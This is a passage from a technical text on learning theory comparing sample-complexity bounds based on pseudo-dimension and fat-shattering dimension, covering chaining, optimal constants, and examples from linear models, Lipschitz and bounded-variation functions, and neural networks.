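The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in planning a study. For the lines a + bx, whose pseudo-dimension is 2, the full formula gives about 256,000 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If a computer stores a and b in 64 bits each, there are at most 2¹²⁸ lines, and the bound for a finite class gives about 18,500. The pseudo-dimension bound is smaller only when each number has more than about 920 bits. Anthony and Bartlett make a similar comparison for perceptrons (yes/no rules based on a weighted sum), where the VC bound is worse for many accuracies but does not depend on the number of bits. The dimension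 bound is still useful because it shows that the required sample remains finite at any numerical precision and grows in proportion to d.

### The squared logarithm

The covering bound for the fat-shattering dimension is

N(ρ, n) ≤ 2 (4/ρ)^(3d log₂(16en/(dρ))), where d = fat(ρ/8) ≥ 1 and n ≥ d

This cover also uses average distance, but its size grows with the number of inputs n. Haussler's argument doesn't apply here, because a random threshold can fall between two functions with hardly any margin on either side, and the fat-shattering dimension doesn't limit such patterns.

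The proof instead rounds all predictions to a grid of about b = 4/ρ levels and starts with a large family of functions that are far apart on average. If we pair up these functions, there is an input where many of the pairs take the same two values, at least two grid steps apart. This gives two subfamilies, one taking the higher value at that input and the other the lower, each containing at least a fraction 1/b³ of the functions. If both subfamilies shatter some set of other inputs with the same thresholds, the whole family shatters that set together with the input that separates them. Each split therefore at least doubles the number of shattered sets, counted with their thresholds, and shrinks the family by a factor of at most b³.

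There are only about (nb/d)ᵈ ways to choose at most d of the n inputs and a grid threshold for each. After about d log₂(nb/d) splits, the family would have to shatter a set of more than d inputs, which is impossible. The family therefore has at most about b^(3d log₂(nb/d)) functions.

The logarithm of this number is 3d × log₂(nb/d) × ln b. The factor ln b comes from the number of grid levels and is of order ln(1/ε). The factor log₂(nb/d) is also of order ln(1/ε), because n = 2m and m is of order d/ε², up to logarithms. The product of these two factors gives the squared logarithm in the theorem.

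### Where the 256 comes from

The scale ε/256 is the product of four losses of precision in the proof for squared loss:

- ERM needs uniform convergence with tolerance t = ε/2, a factor of 2.
- The cover of the losses has radius t/8, a factor of 8. Going from true risks to a second sample halves the tolerance, the cover may use up only half of what remains, and each average is over only half of the 2m examples.
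- Squared loss changes up to twice as fast as the prediction, a factor of 2.
- A cover of radius ρ needs the fat-shattering dimension at scale ρ/8, a factor of 8. The grid has steps of ρ/4, the splits give a margin of one step, and undoing the rounding costs half a step.

For absolute loss the third factor is 1, so the same proof gives fat(ε/128). Levy and Mansour use ε/256 for both losses, which is still valid because the dimension cannot be smaller at a smaller scale.

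How much the 256 matters depends on the class. For the bounded lines of the previous section, fat(γ) is 2 at every scale up to 0.2, so dividing the scale by 256 doesn't change the dimension. For the non-decreasing functions, fat(γ) is 1/(2γ) rounded down, so at ε = 0.1 the theorem uses a dimension of 1,280, while the dimension at scale 0.1 is 5. Ignoring the other constants, this raises the bound from about 3,000 examples to about 679,000. Later proofs have reduced this increase.

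### Covers at many scales

The factor ln(1/ε) in the pseudo-dimension bound comes from applying the union bound to one fine cover. The cover has about (C/ε)ᵈ functions, and the proof ignores how their fluctuations are related. But many of these functions are nearly equal, so their sample averages move together. Chaining, a method that Alon and colleagues trace to Dudley, uses this fact.

Fix the 2m examples again, and choose covers of the losses with radius 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For any function f, let gⱼ be the nearest member of the cover with radius 2⁻ʲ. Then f is the sum of a starting function and a chain of corrections:

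f = g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + …

Values lie in [0,1], so the cover of radius 1 needs only one function. Later covers are larger, but the corrections gⱼ − gⱼ₋₁ between them are smaller, with average size at most 2⁻ʲ + 2⁻⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ = 3 × 2⁻ʲ. Since no correction is larger than 1, the average squared correction is also at most 3 × 2⁻ʲ.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound when the terms are small. Among K functions with average square s, the largest deviation is typically on the order of √(s ln K / m). The table shows how this deviation changes with the radius for d = 10, using Haussler's bound for K and the radius for s.

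| Radius of the cover | ln K | √(radius × ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 27 | 3.7 |
| 1/8 | 41 | 2.3 |
| 1/64 | 62 | 1.0 |
| 1/512 | 83 | 0.4 |

The logarithm of the number of functions grows by the same amount, d ln 2, each time the radius halves, while the average square falls by half. The deviations therefore shrink almost geometrically, and their sum over all scales is at most a constant times √(d/m). Setting this sum equal to ε, and allowing for the failure probability, gives

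m = O( (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² )

Halving ε now multiplies the bound by exactly four. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,300 samples at ε = 0.1 and 5,200 at ε = 0.05, ignoring constant factors.

This kind of calculation gives a smaller sample than the simple proof only at very high accuracy. The last column of the table adds up to about 16 over all radii from 1/2 downwards. A single cover of radius 1/512 gives √83, or about 9, because its functions can have values up to 1. The single-cover figure grows without limit as the radius shrinks, while the sum stays at about 16.

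Anthony and Bartlett write out a chain like this for yes/no functions. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice do the same for real-valued functions in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (2023). Their covering bound also removes the squared logarithm from the sample bound based on the fat-shattering dimension.

The result for yes/no functions is nearly enough for the pseudo-dimension too. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026) rounds each real-valued function down to a grid, which turns it into a constant plus a weighted sum of yes/no functions of the form "is f(x) at least r?". For each fixed r, these yes/no functions form a class with VC dimension at most Pdim(F), so the earlier result applies at each grid level, and a union bound covers all the levels.

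The same method works for absolute loss. The loss is at least r > 0 exactly when f(x) ≥ y + r or f(x) ≤ y − r, and for fixed r each condition compares f(x) with a threshold that depends only on the example. The chained bound for yes/no functions then gives a sample size of order (d + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². The union bound over the grid's levels, of which there are about 1/ε, adds ln(1/ε) to d instead of multiplying d by it.

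## How sharp are the bounds that use the fat-shattering dimension?

Alon, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) proved in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* that a class of functions with values in [0,1] has uniform convergence for every distribution exactly when its fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is finite at every scale γ > 0. Kearns and Schapire had already shown that learning requires a finite dimension at each scale, and Alon and colleagues showed that this is also enough.

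The pseudo-dimension does not provide such a test, because it can be infinite for a class with uniform convergence. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with the class of all functions on the positive integers that satisfy 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ e⁻ˣ. To γ-shatter an input x, the class needs functions whose values at x differ by at least 2γ, which requires e⁻ˣ ≥ 2γ. So fat(γ) is ln(1/(2γ)) rounded down, or 3 at γ = 0.01. The pseudo-dimension is infinite because the functions can vary a little at every input.

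The theorem also covers classes whose dimension is finite at some scales and infinite at others. If fat(γ) is finite, enough data brings all sample averages within 24γ of the true averages. If it is infinite, no amount of data guarantees an error below γ. Later work closed the gap between these two limits.

### Why an infinite dimension defeats learning

Suppose fat(γ) is infinite and a learner will receive m examples. We can choose N inputs that F γ-shatters, with N much larger than m, and draw the examples uniformly from them. Before learning starts, we fix each input's outcome as 0 or 1 by an independent fair coin toss, so an input has the same outcome every time it is drawn.

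Most of the N inputs never appear in the sample. At an unseen input, any prediction v has a loss of v or 1 − v with equal probability, so its average loss is 1/2. However the outcomes are drawn, F contains a function that is at least r + γ wherever the outcome is 1 and at most r − γ wherever it is 0, where r is the threshold at that input. Its loss is at most 1 − r − γ when the outcome is 1 and at most r − γ when it is 0, which averages to at most 1/2 − γ. At unseen inputs, the learner is therefore worse than the best function in F by at least γ on average.

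The learner can make up some of this by memorising the outcomes in the sample. But the sample contains at most a fraction m/N of the inputs, so the average excess risk is still at least γ − m/(2N). With γ = 0.1, m = 1,000 and N = 100,000, this is 0.095. Since the excess risk is at most 1, it exceeds 0.05 with probability at least 4.5% for some setting of the coins. A larger sample doesn't help, because F also shatters larger sets.

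This argument assumes that F need not contain the true function. A later section covers noiseless learning when F does contain it, which follows different rules.

When the dimension is finite, the same calculation with N = fat(γ) shows that a learner needs at least γ × fat(γ) examples to bring its average excess risk below γ/2 for every setting of the coins. Noisy outcomes raise this requirement, because distinguishing a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one with probability 1/2 − ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. If a class of yes/no functions shatters d inputs, the learner may face d such problems at once, which gives the d/ε² in the agnostic lower bound.

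### The smallest error that one scale allows

For uniform convergence, the unavoidable error is 2γ, twice as large as for learning. If fat(γ) is infinite, there are arbitrarily large shattered sets. All thresholds lie between 0 and 1, so any very large shattered set contains a large subset whose thresholds are almost equal to some number r. When inputs are drawn uniformly from this subset, some function in F is at most about r − γ on every sampled input and at least about r + γ on all the others. Its sample average is about 2γ below its true average, even if the sample is very large.

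If all we know is that fat(γ) is finite, the best possible guarantees are an error just above γ for learning and just above 2γ for uniform convergence. The 1997 constant for uniform convergence was 24, which is 12 times the optimum of 2. The table shows how later work reduced this constant, with all scales converted to this text's convention of a margin of γ on each side.

Bartlett and Long, in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (1998, corrected in 2023), lowered the achievable error for uniform convergence to anything above 4γ. The correction replaces a flawed proof of the paper's first theorem and improves the theorem's constant. In 2001, Long reached the optimal scale for learning, but the sample size grew like 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε².

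| Work | Task | Error possible when fat(γ) is finite | Samples needed beyond the order d/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) | uniform convergence | 24γ | logarithmic factors |
| Bartlett and Long (1998) | uniform convergence | anything above 4γ | logarithmic factors |
| Long (2001) | learning | anything above γ | a factor 1/ε and logarithms |
| Colomboni and colleagues (2023) | uniform convergence | an unspecified multiple of γ | none |
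| Aiyer and colleagues (2026) | both | anything above 2γ, or above γ for learning | logarithmic factors |
| Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) | uniform convergence | anything above 2γ | none |

According to Colomboni and colleagues, the best earlier sample size for uniform convergence with error ε was (fat(ε/5) ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant, which they credit to a 1995 paper by Bartlett and Long. In 2006, Rudelson and Vershynin proved sharper bounds on the size of covers in terms of the fat-shattering dimension. Colomboni and colleagues removed the squared logarithm by chaining over these covers, but their bound uses fat(cε) for a constant c that they did not estimate.

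This tradeoff matters when the dimension grows quickly at small scales. For the non-decreasing functions, shrinking the scale by a factor of 10 requires about ten times as many samples. At ε = 0.1, the squared logarithm multiplies the number of samples by only 5.3.

### Aiyer and colleagues build the cover directly

The older proofs built a cover from a largest set of functions that are pairwise far apart, as in the previous section. A finite fat(γ) limits the size of such a set when its functions are more than 2γ apart, so the cover has radius 2γ. Comparing two samples doubles the radius, so the error for uniform convergence is 4γ. Reducing the error to 2γ with this argument requires a cover of radius γ.

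Aiyer and colleagues build such a cover in steps. For γ = 0.1, we can start with the constant function g = 0.5, which is within 0.5 of every function in the class. For each f, we mark an input high if f is at least γ above g there, low if it is at least γ below g, and leave all other inputs unmarked. If every combination of high and low occurs on some set of inputs, then F γ-shatters that set with thresholds given by g, so the set has at most d = fat(γ) members.

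Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran had already shown how to complete patterns with unmarked inputs. On n inputs, a list of n^(O(d log n)) complete patterns is enough to include, for every f, one that agrees with all of f's marks. Each complete pattern gives a new function, which is 0.7 where the pattern is high and 0.3 where it is low. Where the pattern that agrees with f's marks is high, f is between 0.4 and 1, and so within 0.3 of 0.7. Where it is low, f is between 0 and 0.6, and so within 0.3 of 0.3. The list can complete the unmarked inputs either way, because f is between 0.4 and 0.6 there and both new values are within 0.3 of f.

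The radius has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. Repeating the step around each new function lowers it to 0.2, then 0.15, then 0.125. Each round halves the difference between the radius and γ and multiplies the size of the cover by n^(O(d log n)), so the logarithm of the size at radius γ + τ is of order d log(1/τ) log² n. This logarithm grows much more slowly than n, which is enough for uniform convergence with any error above 2γ.

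The learning method of Aiyer and colleagues splits the sample in half and builds a cover of F on all the sampled inputs together with the new patient's record. Instead of running ERM over F, it picks the member of the cover with the smallest average loss on the first half and returns that member's value for the new patient. The cover contains a function within about γ of the best function in F, so the excess risk can be arbitrarily close to γ. Together with the known lower bounds, this makes three properties equivalent: the class is learnable with any excess risk above γ, it has uniform convergence with any error above 2γ, and its dimension is finite at every scale above γ.

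### Alon, Hanneke and colleagues remove the logarithms

The logarithms in n remain because these covers have to be accurate at every input. In October 2026, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues published a proof that removes them. (Noga Alon is also an author of the 1997 paper.) The theorem states that if d = fat(γ) is finite, then

m = O( (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² )

examples are enough for all sample averages to be within 2γ + ε of the true averages, with probability at least 1 − δ. In their notation, where γ is the full distance between a high value and a low one, the error is γ + ε.

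The proof first allows each complete pattern to disagree with the marks of f on a small fraction τ of the inputs. The list then needs only (1/τ)^(O(d log(1/τ))) patterns, however large n is. This is because a learning method can rebuild an approximately correct pattern from about d log(1/τ) well-chosen inputs and their marks. If the inputs and marks are instead guessed at random, the rebuilt pattern still approximates any given pattern with a probability that does not depend on n. A finite list selected from these random patterns then works for every f in the class.

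Repeated halving works as before and gives covers of radius γ + τ, where distance is now the root mean squared difference over the inputs. The logarithm of a cover's size is of order d ln³(1/τ).

A single cover would still leave a logarithm of the sample size in the bound, so the proof uses chaining. The radii in a chain usually shrink to zero, but here they can shrink only to γ, because a finite dimension at scale γ doesn't bound the size of covers at radii below γ. Two successive approximations of f, at radii R and r, may lie on opposite sides of f, so they can be R + r apart, which stays above 2γ. The classical chaining bound would leave an error of 8γ.

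A fact about intersecting balls solves this problem. Let y be the old approximation, x the new one, and r < R. Then some point z is within √(R² − r²) of y and within r of every function that is within R of y and within r of x. The proof replaces x with z. For R = 0.11 and r = 0.105, this lowers the limit on the step from 0.215 to 0.033. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues report that ChatGPT provided the lemma. With radii γ + 4⁻ⁱ, the steps shrink roughly by half each time, and their total contribution is of order √(d/m).

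They also show that the theorem is optimal for a bound that uses the dimension at only one scale. Their hard class resembles the clinic's model with a small correction for each patient's identification number. Each function is a yes/no rule from a class of VC dimension d, slightly shrunk, plus an arbitrary correction that varies by less than 2γ. The correction varies too little to be γ above a threshold in one function and γ below it in another, so fat(γ) is still d. But it can be low for every patient in the sample and high for everyone else, which causes an error of 2γ at any sample size. The yes/no rule adds its own error, which takes the usual (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples to reduce to ε.

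### From averages of f to absolute loss

The theorem concerns the averages of the functions f, while a learner needs the averages of their losses |f(x) − y|. It would be a mistake to use fat(γ) for F as if it were the dimension of the losses. The constant functions shatter only one input. But for two patients with outcomes 0.4 and 0.6, their losses shatter both examples at a margin of 0.05, with both thresholds at 0.15:

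| Constant prediction | Loss for outcome 0.4 | Loss for outcome 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 (high) | 0.6 (high) |
| 0.4 | 0 (low) | 0.2 (high) |
| 0.5 | 0.1 (low) | 0.1 (low) |
| 0.6 | 0.2 (high) | 0 (low) |

The missing step is the triangle inequality from the previous section, which turns a cover of F into a cover of the losses with the same radius. Both 2026 proofs use F only through its covers, so replacing these with covers of the losses gives the same bounds for absolute loss, still with the dimension of F. Aiyer and colleagues take this step in one of their lemmas, for outcomes without noise.

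ERM then has an excess risk of at most 2γ plus sampling error. The term 2γ appears once, not twice, because the best function in F does not depend on the sample. For a total error of ε, take γ = ε/4. This uses up half of ε and leaves the other half for sampling error, so the sample size is

m = O( (fat(ε/4) + ln(1/δ))/ε² )

The textbook bound had fat(ε/256) ln²(1/ε) in place of fat(ε/4). For the non-decreasing functions at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, replacing the first term with the second lowers the dimension from 1,280 to 20 and, with constant factors omitted, the sample size from about 679,000 to 2,300.

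An uneven split of ε is also possible. Setting γ = 0.45ε reduces the dimension to fat(0.45ε) but leaves only a tenth of ε for sampling error, which increases the sample 25-fold relative to an even split. This is worthwhile only if the dimension falls steeply between ε/4 and 0.45ε. The bound requires γ < ε/2, because otherwise 2γ would use up all of ε.

### Why one scale can be too few

The theorem is optimal when fat(γ) is all we know about a class, but we often know the dimension at every scale. For linear functions with bounded weights, for example, fat(γ) is about 1/γ², for reasons that the next section explains. The bound with a single scale then gives a sample size of order

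fat(ε/4)/ε² = 16/ε⁴

At ε = 0.01, the dimension fat(ε/4) is 160,000 and the bound is 1.6 billion examples. But the same class has a dimension of only 100 at scale 0.1. The single-scale bound doesn't use this fact, and allows the class to be as rich in large differences as in small ones. In a chaining argument, large corrections cause the large deviations, and here only a few functions are needed to describe those corrections.

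A bound that uses all scales puts the dimension at each scale into the chain. In 2003, Mendelson and Vershynin showed that the logarithm of the cover size at radius t is at most of order fat(ct) ln(e/t), for a constant c. Combined with Dudley's classical chaining bound, this gives an error of order

α + (1/√m) ∫ √( fat(ct) ln(e/t) ) dt, with t running from α to 1

where α is the radius at which the chain stops, and can be chosen to make the sum as small as possible. The classical bound multiplies α by a constant, but this is harmless when the dimension is finite at every scale, because α can then shrink as m grows.

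Suppose now that fat(γ) = γ⁻ᵖ for some power p. Apart from the logarithm, the integral is over t^(−p/2), and the result depends on whether p is below, equal to or above 2:

- If p is below 2, the integral stays bounded as α goes to 0. The error is of order 1/√m, so 1/ε² examples are enough. Large differences dominate, as they do for a class with finite pseudo-dimension.
- If p = 2, every scale contributes about equally, and the integral grows like ln(1/α) to the power 3/2. The sample size is of order ln³(1/ε)/ε².
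- If p is above 2, the smallest scales dominate and the integral grows like α^(1 − p/2), apart from a logarithm. Balancing the two terms gives an α of about m^(−1/p), so the sample size is about 1/εᵖ.

| Power p | One scale | All scales, up to logarithms | Necessary for uniform convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| 2 | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| 4 | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ |

The non-decreasing functions have p = 1, and a direct argument confirms the smaller bound. Such a function f is the average, over heights s between 0 and 1, of the indicator functions of the half-lines where f(x) ≥ s. The gap between its sample average and its true average is therefore at most the largest such gap for any half-line. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough to limit the gap for all half-lines at once. With δ = 0.05, this is about 184 examples at ε =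 0.1 and 18,400 at ε = 0.01. The single-scale formula gives 2,300 and about 2 million, even without its constant.

### A class for every power

A small change to the 1997 example gives, for any p > 0, a class whose fat-shattering dimension grows as γ^(−p). Let F contain all functions on the positive integers with 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ x^(−1/p). An input x can be shattered at scale γ exactly when x^(−1/p) ≥ 2γ, so fat(γ) is (1/(2γ))ᵖ rounded down.

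For this class we can calculate the error of the sample averages almost directly. The function whose sample average is furthest below its true average takes its largest value, x^(−1/p), at every input that is too rare in the sample, and 0 elsewhere. If x has probability P(x), its frequency in m examples is typically off by at most √(P(x)/m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of x^(−1/p) √(P(x)/m) over all x is at most

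√( (1 + 2^(−2/p) + 3^(−2/p) + …)/m )

This series converges exactly when p is below 2. For p = 1 it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so the error is at most about 1.3/√m. For p = 2 it is the harmonic series, which diverges, but we can stop the sum at x = m because all later values of f are at most 1/√m. The error is then of order √(ln m/m). For p above 2, stopping at the same point gives an error of order m^(−1/p), so the three cases are the same as before.

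The larger sample for p above 2 is unavoidable. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) contains a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity R, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Each of n inputs gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and R is the expected value of the largest average of signed values that any function in the class attains. R is within a constant factor of the error in uniform convergence, apart from a term of order 1/√n.

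R is large when the sample consists of the fat(γ) shattered inputs, each repeated equally often. The signs at one input rarely cancel exactly, and F contains a function that is high wherever most signs are positive and low wherever most are negative. This gives fat(γ) ≤ 4nR²/γ² for every γ ≥ R. If fat(γ) = γ⁻ᵖ, setting γ = R gives n ≥ R⁻ᵖ/4, so an error of ε requires on the order of 1/εᵖ examples.

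No method does better than ERM on the class above, although a lower bound for uniform convergence does not by itself prove this. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from the first N = (1/(2γ))ᵖ integers, and a fair coin flip for each integer fixes its outcome at 0 or 2γ. F contains the function with exactly these outcomes, so the best loss in F is 0. Any prediction at an unseen input has an average loss of at least γ. After N/2 examples, at least half of the inputs are still unseen, so the average risk is at least γ/2. For p = 4 and an error of 0.01, γ = 0.02 and N = 390,625, so every method needs at least about 195,000 examples, even though the outcomes contain no noise.

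## For which function classes do the two dimensions disagree?

For linear functions with unrestricted weights, the pseudo-dimension and the fat-shattering dimension are equal. They differ when the class limits how much its functions can vary, for example by bounding their weights or slope, and the pseudo-dimension can then be infinite while the fat-shattering dimension is finite.

### Linear functions

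Suppose the clinic describes each record and treatment by D numbers, called features, and F contains all weighted sums of them. If no feature is a weighted sum of the others, Pdim(F) = D. Anthony and Bartlett prove more generally that if a class contains all sums and multiples of its functions, its pseudo-dimension is its dimension as a vector space.

One half of the proof is short. There are D inputs with linearly independent feature vectors, and suitable weights produce any D values there. The other half extends the argument that lines cannot shatter three inputs. On D + 1 inputs, the possible value vectors (f(x₁), …, f(x_{D+1})) fill at most D dimensions. So there are numbers c₁, …, c_{D+1}, at least one of them positive, with

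Σ cᵢ f(xᵢ) = 0 for every f in F.

For any thresholds rᵢ, every f satisfies Σ cᵢ(f(xᵢ) − rᵢ) = −C, where C = Σ cᵢrᵢ. If C ≥ 0, no f can be above the thresholds at exactly the points where cᵢ is positive, because the sum would be positive. If C < 0, no f can be at or below the thresholds at exactly those points, because the sum would be zero or negative.

A constant term counts as one more feature, so 20 measurements with a constant give a dimension of 21. Adding all squares and products of two measurements raises it to 231, and adding all third-degree terms as well raises it to 1,771.

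Weighted sums can fall outside [0,1], so a learner may clip them, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Anthony and Bartlett show that applying a non-decreasing function, such as clipping, never raises the pseudo-dimension. Clipping cannot raise the fat-shattering dimension either, because it never increases the distance between two values.

Without a limit on the weights, fat(γ) is also D at every scale, since doubling all the weights doubles every margin. (With clipping, this holds for γ up to 1/2.)

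### A bound on the weights

Now let the feature vectors have length at most R and the weight vectors length at most B, where the length of w is √(w₁² + … + w_D²). The pseudo-dimension is still D, but

fat(γ) ≤ (RB/γ)²

however large D is. Anthony and Bartlett prove this, and MLweb's *Fat-shattering dimension for linear classifiers* writes out the same proof step by step.

Suppose the class γ-shatters n inputs with feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ. For every choice of signs sᵢ = ±1, there is a weight vector w with sᵢ(w·xᵢ − rᵢ) ≥ γ at each input. Adding up these inequalities gives

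w · Σ sᵢxᵢ ≥ nγ + Σ sᵢrᵢ

If Σ sᵢrᵢ is negative, flipping all the signs makes it positive and leaves the length of Σ sᵢxᵢ unchanged. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most B times that length. So Σ sᵢxᵢ has length at least nγ/B for every choice of signs.

If we choose each sign by tossing a fair coin, the products sᵢsⱼ with i ≠ j average to zero, so the expected squared length of the sum is the sum of the squared lengths, which is at most nR². Some choice of signs therefore gives a length of at most √n R. Combining this with the lower limit nγ/B gives nγ/B ≤ √n R, so n ≤ (BR/γ)².

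The bound is exact if every feature vector of length up to R can occur. For n perpendicular feature vectors of length R, a weight vector with a component of ±B/√n along each one gives predictions of ±RB/√n. The class therefore shatters these n inputs at any margin up to RB/√n, so fat(γ) is the smaller of D and ⌊(RB/γ)²⌋.

The two numbers cross at γ = RB/√D. With RB = 1 and a million features, this is 0.001:

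| Scale γ | Norm bound (RB/γ)² | fat(γ) for D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Ignoring constants, for an error of ε = 0.1, the single-scale bound uses fat(0.025) = 1,600 and gives about 160,000 examples, while the pseudo-dimension bound gives 100 million. The bound that uses all scales is lower than both.

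Value functions reach the crossover at larger margins than reward functions do. Q-values can be as large as 100 when β = 0.99, so RB may have to be 100. At a margin of 0.1, the fat-shattering bound is then (100/0.1)² = 1,000,000, and the bound on the weights no longer helps.

### Choosing the right norm

The length of the feature vector can be a poor measure. If a record has a million yes/no entries coded as ±1, its length is 1,000, and with B = 1 the norm bound at γ = 0.1 is 100 million, which is 100 times D. But suppose the reward depends on only a few entries, so that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most V. The random-sign argument still works, with the largest coordinate of Σ sᵢxᵢ in place of its length. The expected size of that coordinate is at most √(2n ln(2D)), which gives

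fat(γ) ≤ 2(V/γ)² ln(2D)

For V = 1, D = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.1, this bound is about 2,900. Anthony and Bartlett prove a bound of the same form with a larger constant.

The exponent 2 also depends on the norm. *The Shattering Dimension of Sets of Linear Functionals* (Mendelson and Schechtman, 2004) calculates the fat-shattering dimension of linear functions on many other convex sets. According to the summary of that line of work in *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026), if the dimension is finite at some scale below 1, it grows at most like 1/γᵖ for some p ≥ 2, and every such p occurs for some norm.

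Because (RB/γ)² does not depend on D, the number of features can be infinite, as in kernel methods, which replace the features with a similarity function between inputs. The pseudo-dimension is then infinite. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* (2021) uses such classes in fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the Q-function through a series of regressions. Its error bound assumes a simulator and a finite set of actions, but does not depend on the dimension of the state space.

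### Functions that vary by a limited amount

Many reasonable reward functions have no natural parameters. For example, recovery may rise and then fall with blood pressure. The total variation of a function on an interval is the sum of all its rises and falls. Consider all functions from [0,1] to [0,1] with total variation at most V. Anthony and Bartlett show that for γ up to 1/2

fat(γ) = 1 + V/(2γ), with the fraction rounded down.

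For the upper bound, suppose the class γ-shatters x₁ < … < xₘ with thresholds r₁, …, rₘ. Let f be a function in the class that is at least γ above the thresholds at the odd-numbered inputs and at least γ below them at the others, and let g be one that does the opposite. Between x₁ and x₂, f falls by at least r₁ − r₂ + 2γ and g rises by at least r₂ − r₁ + 2γ, so the two changes add up to at least 4γ. The same is true for each of the m − 1 neighbouring pairs, so f or g has a total variation of at least 2γ(m − 1), which cannot exceed V.

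Step functions that take only the values 0 and 2γ reach this number, since each jump uses 2γ of the allowed variation. With V = 1, the fat-shattering dimension is 6 at γ = 0.1, one more than for the non-decreasing functions, and 51 at γ = 0.01. It grows without limit as γ shrinks, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

### Functions with a limited slope

A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. This is a common assumption about rewards and values. In medicine, for example, patients with similar records should have similar outcomes.

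Ashlagi and colleagues show that the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ of the 1-Lipschitz functions on any metric space equals the space's packing number at distance 2γ, the largest number of points that are all at least 2γ apart. The proof considers two inputs at a time. If the class shatters x and x′, it contains one function that is high at x and low at x′, and another that does the reverse. The thresholds cancel, as with total variation, so at least one of these functions changes by 2γ or more between x and x′. Because the function is 1-Lipschitz, the two inputs must be at least 2γ apart.

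Conversely, if the inputs are this far apart, the function

f(x) = 1/2 + (distance to the nearest low input − distance to the nearest high input)/2

is at least 1/2 + γ at every high input and at most 1/2 − γ at every low one. It is 1-Lipschitz, and clipping it to [0,1] preserves the margins for γ up to 1/2.

For L-Lipschitz functions the required distance is 2γ/L. On the cube [0,1]ᵏ, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, a grid is the best packing. This gives

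fat(γ) = (1 + L/(2γ))ᵏ, with the fraction rounded down,

which is of order (L/γ)ᵏ. The pseudo-dimension is infinite for every k. With L = 1 and γ = 0.025, the scale that the single-scale bound uses for ε = 0.1, the dimension is 21 for one measurement, 441 for two, about 4 million for five and about 17 trillion for ten. For k above 2, uniform convergence really does require on the order of 1/εᵏ examples, as the previous section showed.

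The same growth appears in contextual MDPs. Modi and colleagues proved in 2018 that if rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the context, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the covering number of the context space. Levy and Mansour point out that their bounds, which do not contain this number, are consistent with that result because the fat-shattering dimension of Lipschitz functions is roughly proportional to the covering number.

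Linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1 are also 1-Lipschitz, but they are a tiny part of the Lipschitz class. With infinitely many features and feature vectors of length at most 1, the linear functions have fat(γ) = 1/γ², rounded down. The full Lipschitz class has infinite fat-shattering dimension at every γ up to 1/2, because the space contains infinitely many perpendicular unit vectors, all √2 apart. A smoothness assumption alone therefore does not make learning possible in this setting.

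### Neural networks: counting weights

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit adds up weighted outputs of earlier units and applies a fixed activation function. The most common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, study activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU. For W weights and L layers, the largest possible pseudo-dimension lies between

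c × W L log(W/L) and C × W L log W

for constants c and C.

The upper bound comes from counting the sign patterns that the network can produce on m fixed inputs as its weights vary. As long as each unit stays on the same straight piece for each input, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and a theorem of Warren limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce. Going through the layers one at a time limits the total number of patterns, which in turn limits m because shattering requires 2ᵐ patterns.

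The lower bound on the pseudo-dimension of deep networks comes from storing many labels in one weight, as its binary digits. The input specifies which weight and digit to read, and later layers extract that digit. A network with about n + m weights can therefore shatter nm inputs, though it needs more layers as m grows. The output is 0 or 1, so the margin is 1/2. So without a limit on the weights, the fat-shattering dimension of deep networks is as large as their pseudo-dimension, up to constants and a logarithm, even at this coarse scale.

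A network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each and one output has 5,569 weights, including a constant term for each unit. In this example, every unit leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest, so that the bounds in the next subsection also apply. The explicit form of the theorem by Bartlett and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 193,000 on the pseudo-dimension, or about 35 per weight.

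This bound is no better than the crudest one, which comes from counting networks. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, there are at most 2^178,208 such networks, so the pseudo-dimension cannot exceed 178,208. At ε = 0.1, either bound implies nearly 20 million examples, ignoring constants.

### Neural networks: measuring weights

The class of two-layer networks with bounded weights and any number of units has infinite VC dimension and pseudo-dimension, but its fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is finite at every scale γ. Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* bounds the fat-shattering dimension using the number of layers and V, the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit. The bounds do not depend on the number of units.

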